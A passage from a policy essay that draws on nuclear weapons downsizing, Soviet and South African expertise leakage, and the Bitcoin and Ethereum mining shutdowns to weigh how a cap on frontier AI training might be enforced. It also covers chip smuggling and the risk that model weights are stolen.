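| Three plants that lost their weapons work | 8,309 | 0 | −100% |
| Nevada Test Site | 4,609 | 1,670 | −64% |

The laboratories' growth is partly misleading, because Los Alamos and Sandia took over some production work from closed plants. According to *Nuclear Weapons Complex* (Rezendes, 1992), Los Alamos and Livermore, the two laboratories that design the nuclear parts of warheads, each had only about 40 experienced designers in 1992. Hundreds of other specialists supported them.

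### Making the ban acceptable

When Clinton announced in 1995 that he would support a complete test ban, he cited assurances from the laboratory directors that the stewardship program could maintain the weapons. He later made the program a condition of American participation in the treaty and promised to consider withdrawing if officials could no longer vouch for an essential type of weapon. The laboratories therefore had a strong influence on whether the ban would last, and their funding gave them a reason to support it.

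This did not persuade the Senate, which rejected the treaty in October 1999. Three former senior officials, Brent Scowcroft, Henry Kissinger and John Deutch, had warned that nobody had shown that stewardship could replace testing in the long term. But the United States continued the halt anyway. It was still maintaining its weapons without explosive tests in 2024, according to NNSA's *Fiscal Year 2025 Stockpile Stewardship and Management Plan* (2024). (NNSA, the National Nuclear Security Administration, runs the weapons program within the Energy Department.)

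Stewardship probably helped sustain the testing halt by weakening the technical case for new tests. Laboratory scientists estimated in 2006 that most types of pit would last at least 85 years. Los Alamos National Laboratory reports that many weapons experts consider the stockpile more robust than when testing stopped. The laboratory is not a neutral judge, but the Federation of American Scientists' *The Stockpile Stewardship Program* also concludes that scientists understand the weapons much better, even though the program's major projects were seriously late and over budget.

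Stewardship also kept designers in secure laboratories, where officials knew who they were and what they worked on. This mattered less than it would have in Russia, because American designers who lost their jobs would have had much better alternatives than selling secrets. The program probably prevented more retirements and career changes than leaks.

### The objection to retention

The main objection to retention is that it preserves, and may improve, the capability that the ban is supposed to limit. Clinton told the Energy Department not to develop new warhead designs but to maintain its ability to do so. Continued weapons research made the ban easier to defend in Washington, but India refused to sign the treaty largely because it let the nuclear powers pursue such research vigorously. The treaty could not take effect without India.

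Some American critics wanted a "minimal" program instead, in which the laboratories would inspect warheads more closely, replace old parts with copies, and cancel most of the new research machines. A passage quoted by the Los Alamos Study Group, which criticizes the laboratories, says the new parts should match the originals as closely as possible, without improvements. Mosher estimates that this approach would have saved $3.3 billion of the $61 billion planned through 2010. Opponents replied that talented people would not join a laboratory without interesting research. They also thought that an unexplained defect would be more likely to lead to new tests under the minimal program.

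Later events partly support the critics. In 2005 Congress called for a study of whether the tools of stewardship could produce a new warhead, and Los Alamos and Livermore drew up competing designs. The project stopped because Congress did not authorize further work, not because the laboratories lacked the skill. In 1997 the Energy Department expected to remake fewer than 50 pits a year, but the 2024 plan calls for the capacity to make at least 80 a year and includes another warhead, the W93.

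The National Institute for Public Policy (2021) makes the opposite criticism, that the country has exercised its design and production skills too little to respond quickly to a surprise. Both criticisms can be right, because stewardship's research funding preserved scientific knowledge much better than manufacturing skills, which faded from lack of use. GAO found in 2000 that at some sites only one or two people still knew a key process. The program's first warhead refurbishment, of the W87, cost over $300 million more than planned and fell about two years behind on a key milestone, partly because plants struggled to restart work that had moved during the downsizing.

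Retention can also become more expensive if each new agreement needs the laboratories' support. In a 2010 report meant to help win ratification of the New START treaty with Russia, the Obama administration projected spending at least $85 billion on weapons and infrastructure through 2021. From 2017, Obama's budget requests and those of the next administration exceeded the projection, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development Appropriations* (2020).

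### Partnerships that depended on a subsidy

The weapons laboratories also looked for civilian work. Under cooperative agreements, a laboratory and a company did research together and usually shared the cost. GAO's *Technology Transfer* (2002) counted 194 such agreements at 12 Energy Department laboratories in 1992, 1,111 in 1996 and 606 in 2001.

The number of partnerships rose and fell with the money Congress reserved for them. For the weapons laboratories and plants, this money grew from $19 million in 1991 to $214 million in the mid-1990s and then fell to nothing by 2001. Active partnerships at the three weapons laboratories fell by more than 60 percent. Some companies ended negotiations when they learned they would have to pay much of the laboratory's costs as well as their own.

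Companies did pay for research they wanted badly enough. The number of contracts under which an outside customer paid the full cost rose from 350 in 1992 to 1,527 in 2001. But the laboratories usually benefited less from these contracts, because the customer's researchers did not work closely with theirs and the customer usually owned any inventions.

Officials told GAO that the partnerships also helped the laboratories recruit and keep experienced staff. The National Academies note that outside work let the laboratories employ more people with relevant skills than the weapons budget could support. A growing list of civilian projects was therefore poor evidence that the laboratories were giving up weapons work, and some of the projects made that work easier to continue.

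### Turning warheads into fuel

Under a 20-year agreement signed in 1993, Russia would take 500 metric tons of highly enriched uranium out of its weapons stocks and sell it to the United States. NNSA estimates that this was enough for about 20,000 warheads.

Less than 1 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that most easily sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share to about 90 percent for weapons, or to less than 5 percent for most power plants. Russian plants mixed the weapons uranium with much less enriched uranium until it was suitable for power plants. The American company USEC then bought the mixture from Tenex, a Russian state company, and sold it to utilities.

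The two main costs of reactor fuel are natural uranium and the work of enriching it. USEC paid for the enrichment, and Russia received a similar quantity of natural uranium in exchange for the natural uranium used to make the fuel, according to World Nuclear News' *Megatons to Megawatts program concludes* (2013). In effect, Russia was selling enrichment work that Soviet plants had done years earlier.

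The two sides argued over the price. GAO reports that by late 2000 USEC had paid about $1.6 billion for more than 3,000 tons of the diluted uranium. Five deliveries had been late, partly because Russia wanted more revenue, and by the end of 1999 USEC had received about 19 tons less than the agreement required.

USEC also had a conflict of interest because the government had created and then privatized it. Its shareholders wanted a profit, while the government wanted Russia to keep diluting weapons uranium whatever the price of fuel. Nuclear Engineering International's *Russian uranium troubles US producers* reports that GAO concluded that USEC had not balanced these aims and that the imports were hurting the American nuclear fuel industry.

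Even so, the last shipment arrived on schedule in December 2013. Over its lifetime, the program met about a third of US reactors' enrichment needs, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Megatons to Megawatts program will conclude at the end of 2013* (2013). Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *A Transparent Success* (2013) reports that it supplied a tenth of US electricity. Nuclear plants produce about a fifth of that electricity, so a third of their fuel would provide only about 7 percent. The higher figure probably describes the program's best years.

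The United States wanted proof that the fuel came from weapons uranium, so its experts watched the processing in Russia, studied the plants' records and took measurements with their own equipment. They had made 359 visits by the time deliveries were 95 percent complete, according to Oak Ridge Today's *Deliveries are 95 percent complete, represents 19,000 nuclear warheads*. Russia wanted to know that the United States would use the uranium peacefully. It could monitor American facilities and review the documents tracking the fuel to a commercial power plant, according to Sandia National Laboratories.

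### Why Russia could not easily take it back

Dilution alone could have been reversed. Enriching natural uranium to reactor grade takes about two thirds of the work needed to reach weapons grade, and Russia had a big enrichment industry that could have done the rest. The greater obstacle to reversal was that the fuel went to the United States, where power plants used it up. To replace it, Russia would have had to enrich new uranium. But the agreement covered only surplus material, and Russia kept thousands of warheads.

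A chip that moves from training to inference stays with its owner, who can easily move it back. A cap could copy some of what made the uranium deal hard to reverse. Owners could send chips to a site that another country controls, or remove the fast links between chips. They could also run the chips on inference until the chips wore out, and not replace them. This would resemble burning the uranium as fuel, but it would take years, and the chips could still be used to cheat in the meantime.

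Payment gave Russia a reason to keep cooperating after its relations with the United States worsened. A government could pay chip owners for each cluster that inspectors confirm they have altered. Inference revenue alone would be a less reliable incentive, because a cap could flood the inference market and lower prices, much as Russian uranium hurt American producers. Owners would then be more tempted to return to training. A guaranteed minimum price would reduce the temptation, but taxpayers might have to pay for it for as long as the cap lasted.

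### Could safety research be the new stewardship?

Paying AI researchers to do safety work would resemble stewardship in several ways. The researchers would keep working on the technology they know, in jobs that officials can monitor, while the most dangerous step remained forbidden. They could also warn the government if existing models proved more dangerous than expected. The laboratories' experience suggests that such funding could make researchers and their employers less hostile to a cap.

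However, improved skill would undermine an AI cap much more directly than it undermined the test ban. A weapons designer could learn much from simulations but could not use them to prove that a new design worked. Mosher reports that experts did not expect the established nuclear powers to deploy a new design without a test, although several countries appear to have built simpler bombs without testing them. An AI researcher who finds a more efficient training method can try it on a small, legal model. If the method works, it reduces the compute needed to train a forbidden model.

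Safety research could produce such methods even if nobody intended it. Safety researchers helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's ratings of its answers. The method then helped turn language models into commercial products. The AI Futures Project's rule that companies publish their safety results would keep any one company from profiting alone, but it would also give the results to developers outside the cap.

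A government could borrow from the minimal version of stewardship and pay mainly for testing and monitoring existing models rather than for better training methods. The boundary between the two would be imperfect, since a researcher who learns how a model works may also see how to make it cheaper. The old objection about talent also applies, because some of the best researchers might find this work dull and leave for places the cap does not reach.

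Part-time grants would be less useful than full-time jobs. In 2001 GAO reported that most of the Russian scientists paid under one American program were still working on weapons of mass destruction and drawing a second salary from their own government. An AI researcher with a part-time safety grant could similarly keep working on capabilities in an unrestricted second job.

The weapons plants suggest that a government could fund research while letting the most worrying practical skills fade. If nobody planned a very large training run or rescued a failing one for ten years, teams would probably lose some of their ability to do so, as the plants lost some of their manufacturing skills. But AI systems that already do much of this work could preserve the skill without any practice, so a government could not count on people forgetting to make a cap safer.

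## Case reports of people, know-how and weapons leaking abroad

Stewardship gave American weapons designers a reason to stay in their laboratories. Many specialists in the former Soviet Union and South Africa had lost any such reason by the early 1990s, and a few later appeared in reports by police, spies and inspectors. These cases are the most direct evidence of leakage, but they are a biased sample because a case usually becomes public only after someone has been careless, greedy or unlucky.

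### Missile engineers bound for North Korea

On 15 October 1992 Russian police stopped 32 engineers at a Moscow airport as they tried to fly to North Korea. Most came from the Makeyev Design Bureau in Miass, in the Urals, which designed missiles for Soviet submarines. A recruiter named Anatoliy Rubtsov had been approaching specialists there since February, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Chronology of North Korea’s Missile Trade and Developments*, a compilation of press reports. Rubtsov posed as a Russian government official but worked for North Korea.

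The offer was $1,500 to $4,000 a month, at a time when $500 was about a year's salary for many Russian scientists. Ten of the recruits traveled to North Korea in August to check that the jobs were real. The authorities kept the October group at a rest house near Moscow for two months, then let them go home. Police stopped a second group in November, bringing the total to 64. A Russian defense expert blamed low wages for the affair. In January 1993 North Korea promised not to employ Russian missile and nuclear specialists, after Russia's deputy foreign minister threatened to suspend diplomatic relations.

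Several news agencies reported the airport arrests at the time, so there is little doubt that a large group tried to leave. A similar report about nuclear physicists is much less certain. South Korean radio said police had stopped 36 of them at Khabarovsk, in the Russian Far East, but CNS notes that Khabarovsk reportedly had no scheduled flights to North Korea.

The police may not have stopped everyone. American, Russian and South Korean intelligence officials later concluded that some of the missile specialists did reach North Korea and offered blueprints and advice, according to the South African news site IOL. IOL dates the arrests to summer 1993 and includes family members in the total, so at least some of its details conflict with the chronology. It also reports that a missile North Korea tested in 2016 appears to share an engine and many design features with an old Makeyev missile.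 The resemblance suggests a leak, but drawings or finished engines could explain it as well as people could.

### A Soviet explosives specialist in Iran

In November 2011 the International Atomic Energy Agency reported "strong indications" that a foreign expert's work had helped Iran develop an explosives system that could be used in a nuclear weapon (IAEA 2011). The expert had spent much of his career in his own country's weapons program. The agency confirmed by three separate routes, including a meeting with him, that he was in Iran from about 1996 to 2002.

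The report did not name him, but RFE/RL, an American-funded broadcaster, identified him as Vyacheslav Danilenko and interviewed him. Danilenko had worked for three decades at Chelyabinsk-70, a secret Soviet weapons laboratory. In 1995, while looking for work, he contacted the Iranian embassy and offered his skill in using explosives to make tiny industrial diamonds.

Danilenko denies having helped a weapons program. He told RFE/RL that he had only lectured on making diamonds, that he understood nothing about nuclear physics, and that the agency's description of him was "black PR". He argued that Iran would never have let him leave so freely if he had known its top secrets.

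David Albright, a former inspector, called the diamond story "preposterous". He pointed out that the official who hired Danilenko ran the center then in charge of Iran's secret nuclear work. He also saw a direct connection in a 2003 Iranian experiment that used an instrument Danilenko had described in a research paper more than ten years earlier. The hiring is better evidence than the experiment, since Iranian scientists could have read the paper without meeting Danilenko.

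Writers also disagreed about Danilenko's background. The journalist Porter (2011) argued in *IAEA's "Soviet Nuclear Scientist" Never Worked on Weapons* that Danilenko had worked only on diamonds from the start of his career. In *Vyacheslav Danilenko*, Gorwitz reviewed the open literature and found that Danilenko had also done explosives research vital to Soviet weapons. Gorwitz's evidence is persuasive about what Danilenko knew, but it cannot show what he taught in Iran.

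The agency's final assessment was more cautious. IAEA (2015) stated only that Iran "could have benefitted" from the expert, and recorded Iran's reply that he had come to help make diamonds. It is therefore certain that he stayed in Iran, nearly certain that he had the expertise, and plausible but unproven that he helped a weapons program.

Cases like this would be common under a capability cap, because much AI knowledge has both permitted and forbidden uses. A researcher might take a job abroad making inference cheaper, and what they learn there might also help colleagues train a forbidden model. The researcher could describe the job honestly in regular interviews, and the interviewers could still miss what the employer did with the results.

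### South Africa's laid-off staff

South Africa stopped its nuclear weapons program in 1989 and dismantled it over the next two years. About 230 people worked in the program at the end, about half of them directly on weapons. The government tried to convert their plant into a commercial business under a new state company, Denel. The conversion looked promising at first, according to the University of Pretoria's *Proliferation Risk Assessment of Former Nuclear Explosives/Weapons Program Personnel* (2007), but the plant closed in 1993 and the remaining staff were transferred or laid off.

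In March 1994 a group of 16 former employees threatened to reveal secrets "to the highest bidder" unless they got better severance terms. Armscor, South Africa's state arms company, obtained a court order forbidding them to disclose anything sensitive. The US Defense Intelligence Agency's *South Africa* (1994), an intelligence message citing South African press reports, adds that the group threatened to expose the program's foreign suppliers and offered to build bombs for anyone who would guarantee their salaries. The message describes them as staff of the Atomic Energy Corporation, which had shrunk from 8,200 employees to 2,900, but this may be a mix-up with Armscor.

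The court order makes it fairly certain that the threat was made. There is no public evidence that any of the 16 sold anything, and people who intended to sell would be unlikely to warn their former employer. The threat looks more like a tactic in a pay dispute, though a foreign buyer could have read about it in the newspapers and made contact.

The Pretoria researchers also surveyed former staff. Of those who were laid off, 71 percent were very dissatisfied, compared with 8 percent of those who transferred to another job in the group and 6 percent of those who resigned. Income fell for 84 percent of the people who became unemployed, retired or started a business, while 78 percent of those who joined another firm earned at least as much as before.

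The study's model of leakage treats financial loss and grudges as the main reasons someone might sell knowledge for personal gain. That is reasonable, but the survey measured discontent, and very few discontented people sell secrets. The study still offers a useful practical lesson, which is that an employer will leave far fewer people angry if it can move them to other jobs before closing a plant or an AI laboratory.

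### The contractors in the Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist who helped Pakistan build its bomb, later ran a black market in nuclear equipment. In September 2004 South African police raided a factory outside Johannesburg and found much of a uranium enrichment plant intended for Libya, packed in 11 freight containers. An official estimated that it weighed 200 tons and was worth about $33 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network*.

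The factory's owner, Johan Meyer, had worked in South Africa's enrichment program in the 1980s. Gerhard Wisser, a German engineer whose company had imported equipment for the country's nuclear program, brought him the job. Wisser told police that one of Khan's associates had proposed it over dinner in Dubai in 1999. The commission was $1 million, and Wisser was going through an expensive divorce.

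Prosecutors dropped the charges against Meyer in return for his evidence. Wisser at first claimed that the equipment was for purifying water, but he pleaded guilty in September 2007. The court convicted him on seven counts involving Libya and Pakistan, as Minty (2007) told the agency's board on behalf of the South African government in *A Minty on illicit international nuclear weapons proliferation network*. The court imposed three years of correctional supervision and a suspended prison term, and confiscated 2.8 million euros and 6 million rand.

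This is the best-documented of the cases, with a guilty plea and 11 full containers as evidence, but the end of a weapons program explains it least. Minty dates the sales to Pakistan from 1986 to 1995, so they began while South Africa was still making bombs. Neither Wisser nor Meyer was an unpaid scientist, and a program of grants for weapons designers would have missed them both. A government enforcing a cap might similarly watch well-known researchers and overlook the contractors who wire and cool large clusters.

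### Arms from Soviet depots

Ordinary weapons left the former Soviet Union in far larger quantities than expertise did. The new states inherited enormous weapons stores, often with unpaid guards and poor records. A United Nations panel reported in December 2000 that 68 tons of small arms and ammunition had gone from Ukraine to Burkina Faso in March 1999 and then on to Liberia, which was supplying rebels in Sierra Leone. In 2005 Ukraine's prosecutor general confirmed that 18 cruise missiles had left the country a few years earlier, 12 for Iran and 6 for China. The missiles were designed to carry nuclear warheads but left without them.

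The total is much less certain than these shipments. The widely repeated claim that $32 billion worth of military property disappeared from Ukraine between 1992 and 1998 comes from a Ukrainian parliamentary inquiry and is very hard to check.

Anyone who can load a rifle can use it, so the buyer needs almost nothing else from the seller. Diverted AI chips fall somewhere between the rifle and the engineer, because the buyer also needs software, electricity and people who can run a cluster.

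| Case | Date | What moved | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makeyev missile engineers | 1992 | 64 people stopped; perhaps some reached North Korea | High for the attempt, moderate for later arrivals |
| Nuclear physicists bound for North Korea | 1992 | Nobody, according to the reports | Low |
| Danilenko in Iran | About 1996–2002 | One specialist | High for the stay, disputed for weapons help |
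| South African weapons staff | 1994 | Nothing known; a threat to disclose | High for the threat |
| South African contractors | 1986–2004 | Equipment to Pakistan; a plant for Libya that police seized | High |
| Arms from Ukrainian depots | 1999–2001 | Small arms, ammunition, cruise missiles | High for the shipments, low for totals |

### Why were there so few cases?

About 125,000 people worked in the weapons enterprises of Russia's closed nuclear cities, according to a Princeton estimate cited by the University of Pretoria. The US Energy Department still considered 35,000 former Soviet experts a concern in the 2000s. By comparison, public records show fewer than a hundred missile engineers who tried to go to North Korea and a handful of people who worked for a worrying government. The mass flight that Western governments feared in 1992 did not happen, even if the true number was ten times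 as high. In a later survey, about a fifth of Russian scientists said they would consider such a move, so many more were open to the idea than acted on it.

The main American programs for weapons scientists began paying people only in 1994. If few specialists left in the two worst years before that, something other than Western aid must have kept them from leaving. Donors naturally prefer to credit aid, and the Makeyev case supports that explanation to some extent, because low pay seems to have driven the engineers to the airport.

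Patriotism may have kept some scientists from leaving. Weapons institutes had selected their staff for loyalty, and many scientists were proud of having defended their country. Family ties probably mattered too, as a missile designer in his fifties might have a wife with her own job, elderly parents and an apartment he could not sell. Emigrants to Boston or Tel Aviv faced some of the same obstacles, but they could take their families to a richer country, while few people would have wanted to raise children in Pyongyang.

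The Russian state also kept more control over its specialists than might be expected from its finances. Police intercepted the Makeyev engineers, and diplomats then pressured their would-be employer. Finally, demand may have been weak. Only a few governments wanted such people, and each had reason to worry that a foreign recruit was a spy. Danilenko, for example, had to approach the Iranian embassy himself.

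A count of cases cannot show which of these explanations is right, because a specialist reaches a foreign program only if several things happen in turn:

number who go = specialists × share with an offer × share of those who accept × share of those who get out

Suppose there were 35,000 specialists, 1 percent had an offer, 20 percent of those accepted, and half of those who accepted got past the authorities. Then 35 people would have left. The total would also be 35 if 10 percent had an offer and only 2 percent of those accepted. In the first case, few people left mainly because few had offers, and a government should concentrate on the buyers. In the second, nearly everyone with an offer turned it down, and cutting specialists' pay could be dangerous. If outsiders learned of one departure in five, they would hear of seven in either case and couldn't tell from that number which case was true.

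The explanations also reinforce one another. A scientist with a small grant may find it easier to be patriotic, and border guards have less to do if few people try to leave. To separate the effects of each explanation, researchers would need to know who refused offers, or to compare similar institutes that differed only in aid or only in security. Intelligence services may have some of this information, but they have little reason to publish it.

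### What a lone recruit cannot bring

Another possible reason for the weak demand is that a single expert was often of little use. Scientists and engineers rely heavily on tacit knowledge, which is skill held in people's heads, hands and working relationships rather than in documents. A recipe can tell a cook to knead dough until it is ready, but the cook learns what "ready" feels like from practice or from another cook.

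For *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed designers at the American weapons laboratories. The designers said their work depended on judgment that took years to acquire. Even their computer programs required an experienced user who knew where the calculations were likely to be misleading. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if one generation of designers retired without training the next, the world could partly lose the ability to make nuclear weapons.

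They also looked at how long later programs took. Soviet spies obtained a detailed description of the American bomb in 1945, yet the Soviet Union needed four more years to test a copy. Britain had sent scientists to work on the wartime project and still took about five years on its own. This fits their argument but doesn't prove it, because much of that time went into producing nuclear material. There is also evidence against their argument. In the 1960s Livermore asked a few young physicists with no access to secrets to design a bomb, and they produced a credible paper design within about three years, though building it would probably have been harder.

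Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley extended the argument to biology in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), which compares several state programs with that of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. The cult had money and university-trained scientists but never harmed anyone with a biological weapon. Even within the Soviet program, a new plant could not rely on an older plant's documents alone and needed help from the older plant's experienced staff. Ouagrham-Gormley attributes much of the difference between programs to management, such as whether specialists could talk to one another and whether teams stayed together. Someone who leaves a team of several hundred takes only a small part of what the team could do.

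The leakage cases mostly fit this account. North Korea tried to hire some 60 people from one design bureau, which makes sense if it wanted a working team. Hiring a group also made the plan much easier to detect, since 32 engineers boarding a flight to Pyongyang are more conspicuous than one. Libya lacked the expertise to build its own enrichment plant, so Khan's network offered a complete one. The Los Angeles Times reports that Meyer, though experienced in the field, found the Pakistani drawings so poor that Wisser lent him another engineer to improve them.

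A single expert can matter more where a team already exists. If Danilenko did help Iran's program, he would have filled a gap for engineers who could do most of the work themselves. Lone recruits therefore probably helped well-advanced countries more than the beginners that Western governments worried about most.

### Code and weights

Much less of this protection carries over to AI. A weapons program could not copy a laboratory, but someone with access to an AI company's servers can copy its training code and the weights of its best model. The copy works as well as the original. The recipient needs suitable chips and some competent engineers to use it, but doesn't need to understand how the model became so capable.

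To train a better model, developers have to choose data, decide which small experiments will predict the behavior of a large run, and notice early when a run is going wrong. Some of this knowledge is tacit, and a thief who had only the code might waste months learning it. But AI companies record far more of their work than weapons plants did, and a thief could also copy those records, which include code, experiment logs and internal messages. The stolen model could then read the records, explain them and write the missing parts. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, so a thief who copied such a model would get something like the help of a junior team as well as the documents.

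People would still matter as long as models could not do all of the research. Barnett suggests that a government would struggle to recruit top researchers into a secret program unnoticed, because there are so few of them. The Makeyev case supports this, at least for large groups. However, limits on researchers' travel would do little to stop the theft of files, and a secret program with stolen files would need to recruit fewer researchers.

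Stolen copies of model weights are also harder to count than missing missiles or engineers. An honest inventory would reveal that a depot had lost 18 cruise missiles, but a company whose weights have been copied still has the originals and may never learn of the theft. Public cases would therefore be an even worse guide to the amount of leakage than they were after 1990.

Time doesn't help much either. The Pretoria researchers expect former weapons staff to become less of a risk as their memories fade and their technology becomes outdated, although an old design would still suit a buyer who just wants a bomb. A model file doesn't degrade, and faster chips make it cheaper to run. Barnett argues that once other countries know a dangerous model exists, its owner may be unable to prove that every copy is gone, even if it is. He considers training or releasing such a model almost impossible to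 reverse, but thinks governments could recover from a failure of chip monitoring.

A company winding down its research would therefore have to restrict access to its weights and code before announcing any cuts, because an angry employee could copy a model in the hours between hearing about a layoff and losing access. A government would have more time to find jobs for displaced researchers, who might look for work for months.

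## What has happened to computing hardware when its use was cut off

Chips, unlike model weights, cannot be copied. When hardware loses its use, its owner has to move it, sell it, use it for something else or switch it off. Cryptocurrency miners faced that choice twice in 2021 and 2022. Their response is easier to measure than that of the Soviet arms plants because anyone can estimate a cryptocurrency's total computing power from its public records.

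### China's ban on Bitcoin mining

Bitcoin mining is a contest in which computers guess numbers, and the first to find one that fits adds the next batch of transactions to the currency's records and earns new coins. A network's hashrate is the number of guesses all its machines make per second, usually given in exahashes (10^18 guesses).

China had 75.53 percent of the world's Bitcoin mining in September 2019 (Rauchs, 2021, *Geographic shift*). Its share was already falling sharply before the government banned mining in June 2021 (Rauchs, 2021, *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus*). The worldwide hashrate fell by 38 percent that month, roughly matching China's remaining share, so most Chinese miners seem to have switched off at about the same time.

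Within six months, the world total had almost returned to its level before the ban. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) reports a rise from a low of 57 exahashes per second on June 27 to 194 on December 21. Miners had shipped many machines abroad, mostly to the United States, Kazakhstan and Russia.

| Share of Bitcoin mining | Before the ban | August 2021 | January 2022 | Late 2025 |
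|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | about 38% | 0% | 21.1% | 14% |
| United States | 16.8% | 35.4% | 37.8% | 37.8% |
| Kazakhstan | 8.2% | 18.1% | 13.2% | no figure |
| Russia | 6.8% | 11.2% | 4.7% | 15.5% |

The figures for late 2025 come from a different data provider, so small changes between the last two columns mean little.

China's reported share of Bitcoin mining in August 2021 was zero, which was almost certainly wrong. In September it jumped to 22 percent, and the Cambridge researchers doubt that anyone could have built so many hidden sites in a month. They think it more likely that many miners never stopped, and at first used proxy servers to make their machines appear to be in other countries. Germany and Ireland, for example, had sizable shares in the data but no known mining industry. The data came from locations reported by mining pools, groups of miners who share their earnings,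 and the ban gave miners a reason to falsify their locations.

Bitcoin mining has continued in China. Blockhead's *China Reclaims Position as Major Bitcoin Mining Hub Despite 2021 Ban* (2025) attributes the recovery to cheap electricity and surplus data centers in provinces such as Xinjiang. Spirkovski's *China’s Underground Bitcoin Mining Rebounds to 14% of Global Hashrate Despite Ban* reports that Canaan, which makes mining machines, got 2.8 percent of its revenue from China in 2022 and 30.3 percent in 2024. The worldwide hashrate had passed 1,000 exahashes per second by late 2025, so China's reported 14 percent share was about 140 exahashes per second. That is nearly twice what China had just before the ban, although newer machines make more guesses with the same electricity.

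Not every country that took in the machines kept them. Kazakhstan's hashrate peaked in October 2021. The country then had power cuts and a week-long internet shutdown, and its government raised taxes on miners and pursued unregistered ones. A country that refuses to join an AI cap might welcome displaced chips and then find it lacks the electricity to run them.

Bitcoin mining is much easier to hide than frontier training. Each machine works alone and needs little more than power and an ordinary internet connection, so a miner can scatter machines over many small sites. The ban is therefore a better guide to what might happen to small AI clusters than to large ones. Small clusters could still run a dangerous model or test new training methods. The ban also shows that a country acting alone can achieve little when owners can ship their equipment abroad.

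### Ethereum's unwanted graphics cards

Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, ended mining on September 15, 2022, when it switched to a system called proof of stake. This system chooses participants at random, favoring those who have locked up more of the currency as a deposit, so a faster computer gives its owner no advantage. De Vries (2022), in *Cryptocurrencies on the road to sustainability*, estimates that the switch, known as the Merge, cut the network's power demand by at least 99.84 percent.

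Most of the displaced hardware was probably graphics cards (GPUs), which are also used for video games. Hashrate Index, which tracks the mining industry, valued Ethereum's mining cards at $7.19 billion. The cards could mine other cryptocurrencies, but each had its own kind of mining puzzle. To compare the networks, Kiffer, Skorik and colleagues (2023), in *The PoW Landscape in the Aftermath of The Merge*, looked up how quickly 12 popular cards solved each puzzle and converted the results into equivalent Ethereum mining power. They found that at the peak, at least 41 percent of Ethereum's mining power had moved to other coins. Five months later, at least 12 percent was still mining them.

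A simple forecast came close to this result. The Block's *What's left for Ethereum GPU miners after the Merge* reports that, shortly before the Merge, a mining company executive estimated that other coins could profitably absorb about 100 trillion guesses per second. Kiffer and colleagues measured an increase of 116 trillion in March 2023, out of the 874 trillion that Ethereum had before. A government planning a cap could similarly estimate how many chips the inference market would absorb at prices that cover the chips' running costs.

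The miners who stayed earned about 88 percent less for the same computing. Ethereum had paid miners $22.1 million a day, while Ethereum Classic, the coin that took in the most machines, paid about $0.5 million. A coin's total rewards do not grow when more miners arrive, so each newcomer reduces what the others earn. Some people kept mining at a loss because they hoped the coins would rise in value or wanted the heat. Inference should absorb extra chips better than mining did, since customers use more inference when prices fall.

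Nobody knows what happened to most of the other cards. De Vries notes that researchers cannot trace former mining cards to gamers or cloud companies. The Block's *GPU miners left searching for profit post Merge* reports an estimate that 20 to 30 percent of miners shut down completely, but this does not show how many of them sold their cards. Those who did sell would have faced falling prices. Three popular Nvidia models had already lost about 60 percent of their price in the year to August 2022, partly because of a wider slump in cryptocurrency and presumably also because owners knew the Merge was coming.

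Few of the cards went into AI. A consulting firm estimated that only 5 to 15 percent of mining GPUs could be adapted for it, according to PC Gamer's *Cryptominers hope they can find a second life*. One reason is their limited memory. A large model has to fit in the combined memory of the chips that run it, and an RTX 3070, a typical mining card, has 8 gigabytes, while an H100 has 80. Miners also connected their cards through slow links, because mining requires very little communication between cards.

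Two large cryptocurrency miners, Hut 8 and HIVE, moved graphics cards into AI and other heavy computing, but both reported major losses around that time. HIVE also bought $66 million of Nvidia GPUs for the new business. Most AI customers preferred large cloud companies with better facilities and more support staff. Owning equipment that could do the work was therefore not enough to win customers, as small American machine shops had found when they lost defense orders.

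### The power connection outlived the machines

Bitcoin miners use chips that can only mine, so they could convert only their sites to AI, with the land, buildings and grid connections. Space with power was scarce even in 2022, when 250,000 to 500,000 new Bitcoin machines reportedly sat unused because miners had too few racks for them. Some Bitcoin miners took over space that Ethereum miners had left.

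AI companies have since outbid the Bitcoin miners for these sites. In June 2026 the developer AiOnX paid $500 million for a major stake in the miner Genesis Digital Assets, and it plans to turn Genesis's sites into AI data centers (Amir, 2026, *A top data center provider is spending $500 million*). CleanSpark has signed a $6.6 billion AI lease, and Core Scientific plans to stop mining Bitcoin by the end of December (PRISM MarketView, 2026, *CleanSpark and Core Scientific Bet Big on AI*). The discarded mining chips have no other use, according to PC Gamer's *Ever-opportunistic bitcoin miners in the US*.

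These conversions succeeded because a richer industry wanted the electricity. A cap would remove some of that industry's demand, so AI data centers could not count on a similar buyer. A government that compensated owners should still value the power connection separately from the chips. If it paid for a whole data center as though everything inside had become worthless, the owner could keep the money and lease the site to someone else.

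### Chips that crossed the export controls

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China. Although the controls don't limit the chips' use elsewhere, they give some idea of how many chips get past restrictions when buyers still want them.

In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. With a range that wide, an inspector cannot say how quickly a secret project could train a model on the missing chips.

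Far fewer chips appear in prosecutions. In December 2025 the US Department of Justice announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a smuggling case involving at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips, some of which never left the country. Authorities had seized more than $50 million in chips and cash. At roughly $31,000 per chip, the price implied by the draft AI treaty, $160 million would buy about 5,000 chips. That is under 4 percent of the median estimate for 2024, though the case also ran into 2025. As with weapons scientists, court records are a poor guide to total leakage.

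Five thousand H100s linked together could reach the draft treaty's training ceiling in a little over two days. Smuggled chips are probably spread among many buyers, which makes linking them harder. But Barnett points out that tracking a large share of the world's chips is not enough if there are still enough untracked ones for a big training run. Smuggled chips may also be missing from the financial and supply records that investigators would use to find them. Governments could make the problem worse by stockpiling chips before a cap took effect.

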